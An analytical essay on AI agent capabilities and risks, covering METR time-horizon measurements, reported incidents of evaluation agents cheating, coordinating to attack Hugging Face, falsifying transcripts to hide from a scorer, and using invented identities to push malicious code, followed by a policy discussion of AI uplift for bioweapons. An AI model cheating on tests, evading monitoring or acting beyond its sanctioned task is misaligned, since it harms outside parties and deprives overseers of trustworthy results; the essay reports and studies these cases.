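METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how far agents have come since AutoGPT. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, over a hundred in all and mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve of this general form:

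P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A horizon of four hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so they probably take longer than somebody who does similar work every day.

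METR's data allow a test of LeCun's formula. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If random slips caused its failures, each run of a task near its horizon would be like a coin toss, and all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 × ½⁶). Most of its failures therefore depended on the task. Trying again helps only with the remaining third, which also limits what a criminal gains by repeating the same attack.

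For many jobs, a 50% or 80% chance of success is far too low. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR (2026) also warned in March that errors in the human completion times probably make the 50% horizons of the most capable models too long. One correction would shorten them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

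In June, cheating made the measurement unusable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests, or used forbidden methods, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated.

| Runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
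|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The cheating also matters for the argument about scripts, because nobody at METR wrote a script that told the model to look for hidden answers, although METR thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

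In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

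Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

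Agents fall well short of METR's estimates at 80% success, although the 46% rate on such long tasks seems close to METR's findings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If a constant error rate gave 46% success on a three-hour task, it would give 80% on a task of about 50 minutes. So agents in real offices apparently fail at many short jobs for reasons unrelated to length, perhaps because they lack context that every employee has.

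Naam's figures are strong evidence that agents cannot yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence about harm, because an agent can be bad at many office jobs and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI did things that their harness was supposed to prevent. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its public products have, but it had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

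METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents got around this isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, 93% were unsolved.

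The agents also divided up the work. One of them became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. METR's investigators randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work that led back to the coordinator. People had launched all of these agents but did not give out the assignments. Some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to get information for the others.

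The models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read what led up to each step. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and did it anyway. One paused over this but continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

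The agents were apparently trying to get a better test result. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR's explanation fits the timing better, because the agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

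Hugging Face staff who worked on their company's inquiry saw no intent to do damage. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. The agent's great persistence on an unfinished task was enough to cause trouble.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and its staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

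OpenAI could have found out much earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed, or failed to act on, several such signs. OpenAI also had programs that check models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

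This makes an earlier judgment by METR look too hopeful. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI could notice it, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. By then, agents in training at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages since 12 May. METR did add that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. In July, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small passages that the agents had falsified to hide what they were doing from the scorer.

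METR's report has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says that the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The scale of the attack seems well established, since the evidence for it is a copy of the message board, but any explanation of why hundreds of agents acted as they did is less certain.

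### The British tests

A few days after OpenAI traced its agents, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a similar problem. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

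In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. An agent also left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

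AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to find the limits of what the models could do. No agent broke out of its system. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated the people they contacted as real or as part of a simulation.

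On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the agents had not been monitored while they worked.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The name recalls stories in which a wish comes true in a way the wisher never wanted. It fits both incidents because it doesn't imply that the machine was malicious or that anyone ordered the harm.

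### Negligence or a warning?

Newport blames the experimenters for the attack on Hugging Face. He points out that millions of software developers use agents every day with minimal problems, and calls the harm from such experiments "entirely avoidable". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. OpenAI also describes it as a warning shot.

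These views are largely compatible, because Newport explains who was at fault, while the investigator draws conclusions about what the systems do when restrictions fail. If a zoo leaves a cage open and a tiger attacks someone, the zoo was negligent, but the tiger is also dangerous. Newport's comparison with experimental self-driving cars implies the same, since releasing them onto the interstate would be reckless only if they were likely to crash.

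The two sides disagree about what to expect next. If bad practice was the whole problem, careful companies can go on building more capable agents without such incidents. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which measured after the attack how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT, so the people who write the script evidently have a great deal of control.

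But a hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. If an agent attacks other systems in one run in a hundred without these protections and one in 10,000 with them, a million protected runs would still include about a hundred attacks. The actual rate in ordinary use may be far lower, since most users don't set impossible hacking tasks, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. However, a more capable agent could do more damage in the cases that remain.

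AISI's results also suggest that the model matters as well as the script. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough, because the runs used two networks and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Even so, if all the agency belonged to the people who wrote the script, one would not expect the result to depend so much on which model the script called.

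Newport's explanation of the recklessness also fits AISI poorly. He attributes OpenAI's behaviour to its obsession with superintelligence, but AISI isn't trying to build superintelligence and has no competitors to beat. It says open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Organisations with better motives than Newport sees at OpenAI can make the same mistake, especially when each new model can do things the last one couldn't. This is a reason to want the outside intervention he recommends, but also to doubt that ordinary good practice will always be enough.

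### What Noah Smith had missed

In 2023, Smith argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they only talk. Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explains why he has become much more worried. He thinks he would still have been right if he had written about "chatbots", but he had wrongly treated chatbots as the only way to use a language model.

He had missed that computer code is a language too. Code is easier to learn than English in one respect, because a computer can check whether a program works. He credits reinforcement learning on checkable results with much of the progress since then. A chatbot can get something done only by persuading a person to do it, but code takes effect when a computer runs it, and a harness can run it without anyone's approval.

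This also weakens Smith's old point that nobody would let a chatbot's paragraphs control important machines. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing equipment in rich countries run on software, and he expects AI to write nearly all of it soon. He argues that if a rogue system shut that software down, people would begin to starve within weeks, and that there might be too few programmers left who could repair it. He cites a trial by Anthropic in which people who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who wrote the code by hand.

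His greatest fear is a terrorist who uses an AI agent to design viruses and then hack automated laboratories that can make them. He worries less about starvation, because several companies make capable models and one of them could probably fix what another had broken. He thinks extermination by robots is even further off, since AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

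## The argument that published knowledge does not make a bioweapon

In 2023 Noah Smith had dismissed the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons, because anything a model could teach about weapons was already in print. Many specialists in biological weapons still think AI adds little to the danger, and their reasons are better than Smith's were, because they have studied how weapons programmes go wrong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

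1. A language model repeats what people have published.
2. Published knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.
3. The main obstacles are skill, materials, production and delivery, and text supplies none of these.
4. So a language model adds little to the danger.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) made most of this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that anyone with above-average search skills can find much, if not all, of the relevant information, and that learning to handle living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about that year's public models. It added that nobody had yet shown in detail how easier access to information would lead to harm.

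### What went wrong in the weapons programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of staff at its height, but still had trouble copying its own work. One Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years of testing, and the final product differed from the original.

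Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, tells this story in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She blames the delay largely on missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. The recruits needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her that it had taken them about two decades.

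Her clearest example of tacit knowledge comes from outside weapons research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists suspected they were invented. Later, one of the Soviet scientists showed colleagues in Britain how he did it. He hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin, whereas they had used animal fat. A language model could tell anyone which grease to use, but even after watching him, his colleagues needed about a year of practice to match his results.

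Tacit knowledge can also belong to a team, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an earlier article (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), argues that organisation and management matter as much as information, and that secrecy damages both. The leaders of a hidden programme stop their staff from talking freely, so a person with a problem may never meet the colleague who has solved it. They also tend to promote people for loyalty, and South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

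Outside governments, the main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* says it was worth about $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to kill people with biological agents, and as far as anyone knows it failed every time. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The summary of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), reprinted by Lawfare, calls the biological programme a failure but says the chemical one was more capable than the subway attack suggested. At the report's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference by saying that a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

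Aum's failure is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the people running the biological programme had no expertise in the agents they chose, and one of Olvera's readers calls it a case of "freakish incompetence". If so, the failure is little guide to what a competent group could do. Bleek also concludes, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

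The Soviet record is limited in a different way, because Soviet factories had to supply an army with weapons in quantity, which is harder than what many terrorists would attempt. A contagious disease also spreads on its own, so large-scale production and delivery might matter less. But even people with money, time and detailed instructions have often failed, which strongly supports the claim that a lack of published knowledge was not the main obstacle in the past.

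### One step or all of them?

The two sides can agree about this history and still disagree about AI. In the following invented example, a group must complete five steps, and its chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others.

| Invented case | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% at every step | 0.032% |
| AI helps greatly with one step | 90% at one, 20% at the other four | 0.144% |
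| AI helps moderately with every step | 40% at every step | 1.02% |

Raising the chance of success at one of the five steps from 20% to 90% makes overall success 4.5 times as likely. Raising it to 100% would make overall success only five times as likely, because the other four steps could still fail. Doubling the chance at all five makes overall success 32 times as likely, even though none of the steps has become easy.

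Sceptics usually have the middle row in mind. They think AI speeds up the search for information but leaves the rest of the work as hard as before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments cover only the design of an agent and leave out everything that must happen before it becomes a weapon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has the bottom row in mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares a future model to technical support that stays with an unskilled person for weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong. If he is right, the model would help with the other obstacles too, so it matters little that information was never the main one.

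The example leaves out that a group may be able to retry a failed step. With five independent attempts at each step, its chance of passing that step rises from 20% to 67%, and its chance of completing the chain rises to about 14% without any AI. Real groups can't repeat every step this freely, since failures cost money and may attract the police. A badly run group may also learn nothing from its failures.

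Averages can also mislead. Suppose 99 out of 100 groups have a 19.3% chance of success at each step and the other group has a 90% chance. The average chance at each step is still 20%, but the average chance of completing the chain is about 0.62%, nearly twenty times the figure in the top row, and almost all of it comes from the one skilled group. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were also more worried about skilled people than novices. An argument that AI can't turn a beginner into a weapons scientist, even if sound, doesn't apply to a trained virologist who wants to do harm.

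Nobody outside government can replace the invented percentages with good estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical bottlenecks they face is confidential.

### Does a model only repeat what is published?

A model can produce something new by combining published findings that nobody has put together. People did this long before language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described the effects of fish oil on the blood, while another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson put their published findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, an idea that had not appeared in print.

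A language model can combine papers in this way on a much larger scale. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, told Transformer that getting an answer "synthesized" is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Amodei adds that search engines never provided everything a weapon-maker would need, because some important steps and much practical know-how are not widely known.

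Sceptics can answer that a new combination is only a hypothesis. Doctors still had to test fish oil on patients. A model also produces false combinations that look as convincing as true ones, and a beginner can't tell them apart. This is a good argument that the information is less useful than it looks, but it doesn't support the claim that models only repeat what is published.

That claim is even weaker for biological design tools, specialised AI systems that predict how proteins behave or propose new ones, because their output may not appear anywhere in the literature. In 2022 researchers at a drug-design company reported that their software listed about 40,000 candidates when they asked it for toxic molecules instead of medicines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that nobody had made any of them or knew whether all of them could be made. Pharmaceutical companies often spend years on a promising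 idea before it fails. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* likewise calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

Design tools are also hard to use. The reporter who wrote Transformer's article has a doctorate in neuroscience, and her eyes glazed over when she looked up a protein in one public database. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send such questions to AI agents within a few years. The agents would choose the tools, run them and explain the results in ordinary language. They would not make anything, though, so the sceptics' point about physical testing would still apply.

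### Can advice or hired help replace skill?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the tacit-knowledge argument. They argue that words can convey most of what a determined person needs for a technical project, and that models available in 2024 could already give useful guidance. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemical work on his own to build a bomb. His case shows how far a patient amateur can get in chemistry, but Aum also succeeded in chemistry while failing in biology. If Danzig is right about the difference between the two fields, his case is weak evidence about bioweapons.

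Götting gives a more interesting reason to doubt the tacit-knowledge argument. After a model outscored most expert virologists on a written test of practical troubleshooting, he began to suspect that people call some knowledge tacit only because they, unlike a model, can't keep so many scattered details in mind without years of experience. On this view, an expert's "feel" is partly a large collection of facts about what tends to go wrong. Harvard's Belfer Center also lists replacing "previously tacit knowledge" among the ways models could help inexperienced people.

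Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner can't judge whether such advice is correct, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone manual skill. Conditions also differ between laboratories, so somebody has to notice the differences and adjust. Mistakes are harder to find than in programming, because it may take weeks to learn that a biological experiment has failed, and the failure often gives no clue to its cause. A model can only diagnose problems the user has noticed and described.

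A camera might partly solve this problem. The interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an assistant that could look at cells and tell whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that judgment and thought the process would always need a person somewhere. Olvera is less sure, and writes that AI systems can give feedback on laboratory work from live video and that automated systems can absorb experts' small judgments if people tune them repeatedly.

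Experts also disagree about how much skill the work requires. A reader with experience of handling DNA told Olvera that she had somewhat exaggerated the difficulty, and that early university training covers most of what she describes. Even if the reader is right about the individual tasks, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is largely about the difficulty of fitting many tasks together. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. She then had him go through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else they would need to know. He ended by admitting that it wasn't so simple.

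Laboratories for hire might let someone avoid much of this work. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, often with robots, so the customer needs less manual skill. Sceptics answer that today's automated laboratories do particular jobs well because experts have spent a long time setting them up. Olvera adds that no legitimate laboratory would carry out the dangerous parts, but acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes proper regulation, which isn't yet in place. Even her most sceptical interviewees expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. The claim that text can't supply skill is therefore much better supported for 2026 than for later years.

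### Why so few people try

Biological attacks are extremely rare, and lack of skill may not be the main reason. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year. Yet Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent them.

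Olvera's explanation is that diseases make bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious disease or control its timing, and it may infect the attacker's own side. Bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes conventional attacks and cyberattacks easier to plan, so she sees little reason to expect it to shift attackers towards biology. This argument is persuasive about people with political or military aims, but less so about somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible.

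Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is the gap between what models make possible and what people attempt. He believes few people have had both the ability and the motive to release a plague, since those with the ability usually have a career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the ability to people who have the motive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in a million would start a plague if able to. Among 10,000 capable people, there is about a 1% chance that even one is willing, while among 10 million, about ten would be.

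Those ten would still need to work in secret for months, and Amodei concedes that most disturbed people may lack the patience. He calls this "flimsy protection", pointing out that the September 11 hijackers prepared for a long time. Nobody knows how many people are capable of an attack now, either. Two experts Olvera consulted estimated how many American academics have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes, one at 6,000 to 10,000 and the other at 40 to 70. If the lower estimate is right, the absence of attacks is very weak evidence about motive, because so few people could have carried one out.

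### Whether AI helps the defence more

Some sceptics accept that AI could help an attacker but expect it to help everyone else more. An article in Persuasion grants that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but suggests they could also use it to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such threats. It warns that banning advanced AI might prevent both.

Designing a vaccine is often the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Most of that time went on trials and production. Sceptics who think physical work holds back attackers should expect it to hold back defenders too.

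Defenders have advantages that Aum lacked. They can work openly, hire the best people and use existing factories. If AI mainly helps those who already have skill and equipment, as the sceptics argue, it should help defenders more than terrorists. Amodei answers that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. He therefore expects prevention to remain the main protection for now, though he also wants investment in vaccines, cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment.

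Earlier detection may be AI's most useful contribution to defence. If infections double every three and a half days, noticing an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when one-sixteenth as many people have been infected. Kathleen Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, suggests using AI to spot unusual outbreaks and to search records for signs that a country is breaking the treaty against biological weapons. She thinks AI-enabled bioweapons remain a distant possibility. She also sees limits to the defensive uses, because AI systems can't easily assess tacit skill or work out what a suspect laboratory intends, and false or missing data can make their assessments wrong.

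None of these defences appears automatically. Transformer reports that the US government cut nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, describe a similar loss of expertise in the offices that deal with chemical and biological weapons. They complain that imagined AI attacks dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine. They accept that the worries about AI may be valid, but they don't want them to draw attention away from existing threats before someone has done a proper threat assessment.

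Some of the most useful precautions don't depend on how much AI helps. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. One such measure is to require companies that sell custom DNA to check what customers order. In February 2026 American law still did not require this, although a Republican and a Democratic senator had just introduced a bill that would.

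## What trials and tests of AI help in biology have found

The history of weapons programmes suggests that published knowledge was rarely the main obstacle, but it can't show how much a language model would have helped. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with AI, compared with other available help. Someone who gets a useful answer from a chatbot might have found it with a search engine anyway. Most studies therefore give one group the internet and another group the internet plus AI, and compare how often they succeed:

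uplift = success rate with internet and AI ÷ success rate with internet only

If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it, the uplift ratio is 2. It is also 2 if the rates are 0.002% and 0.001%, so the ratio means little unless we know the success rate without AI.

Studies also differ in their participants, who may be novices or trained biologists, and in their tasks. Participants may answer questions, write a plan or work in a real laboratory, where researchers use harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. Written plans are easy to collect, but somebody has to judge whether they would have worked. Researchers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A model that refuses every question gives no uplift until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

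### Two early trials of written plans

In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability. Teams with one model did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

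Because the trial had so few teams, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement in the plans, of about two standard deviations. With an improvement that large, the average plan written with AI would be better than about 98% of those written without it. The models also had their normal safeguards and refused some requests.

A few days later, OpenAI published a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave half of each group access to GPT-4, and the biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI found that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift.

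That conclusion depended partly on a correction for the number of comparisons. If researchers make ten independent comparisons and there are no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Requiring stronger evidence from each comparison reduces this risk but misses more real effects. Even Gary Marcus argued at the time that OpenAI's correction was too strict and that the biologists' results were worrying. With 25 people in each group, even an uncorrected test would detect a true difference four times in five only if that difference were at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

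### A written test on which models beat virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any help except AI or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also reports this comparison. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. Noah Smith cites the scores in Noahpinion to explain why he now fears AI-assisted bioterrorism.

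The experts' score is low partly because the marking is harsh. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and people get credit only if they identify all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and the judgments are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%. The model's lead on each judgment may therefore be smaller than its doubled score suggests. But the harsh marking is partly justified, because a single wrong judgment can ruin an experiment.

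Models have improved since then. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest ones scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best human virologists. These scores are strong evidence against the claim that models know only what is in textbooks, but they don't show that a person with a model could do the work. One AI developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out a whole biological misuse project.

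### Novices answering questions with AI

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices' use of such models to answer questions. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people without a scientific background worked through written questions for two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

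Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

However, the models often did better alone than with a novice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored about 28%, while o3, one of the models available to them, had scored 43.8% by itself. A novice can ask the wrong question or reject a right answer in favour of a wrong one.

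The written part relied on only ten people, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found test questions online. Those problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference. The claim that AI adds nothing to a search engine is no longer plausible for written tasks.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

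The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models but no scientific instructions, so they had to look up the methods and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

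The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no significant difference on any individual task either. The AI group's biggest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was slightly wider and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

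Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced it was helping, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. One author, Joe Torres, told the Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

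Sceptics can fairly cite this trial as the best direct evidence for their view. Models that outscored virologists on written tests did not measurably help beginners finish the tasks. The trial also left out many obstacles that a terrorist would face, such as setting up a laboratory, acquiring materials, avoiding the police and combining the separate tasks into one project.

But one result counts against the sceptics. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Nine people, five of them without AI, completed all three core tasks after at most 156 hours in the laboratory. These novices picked up enough tacit knowledge for a simplified task by reading, watching videos and trying again. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak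 (2026) warn against relying on inexperience for security because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

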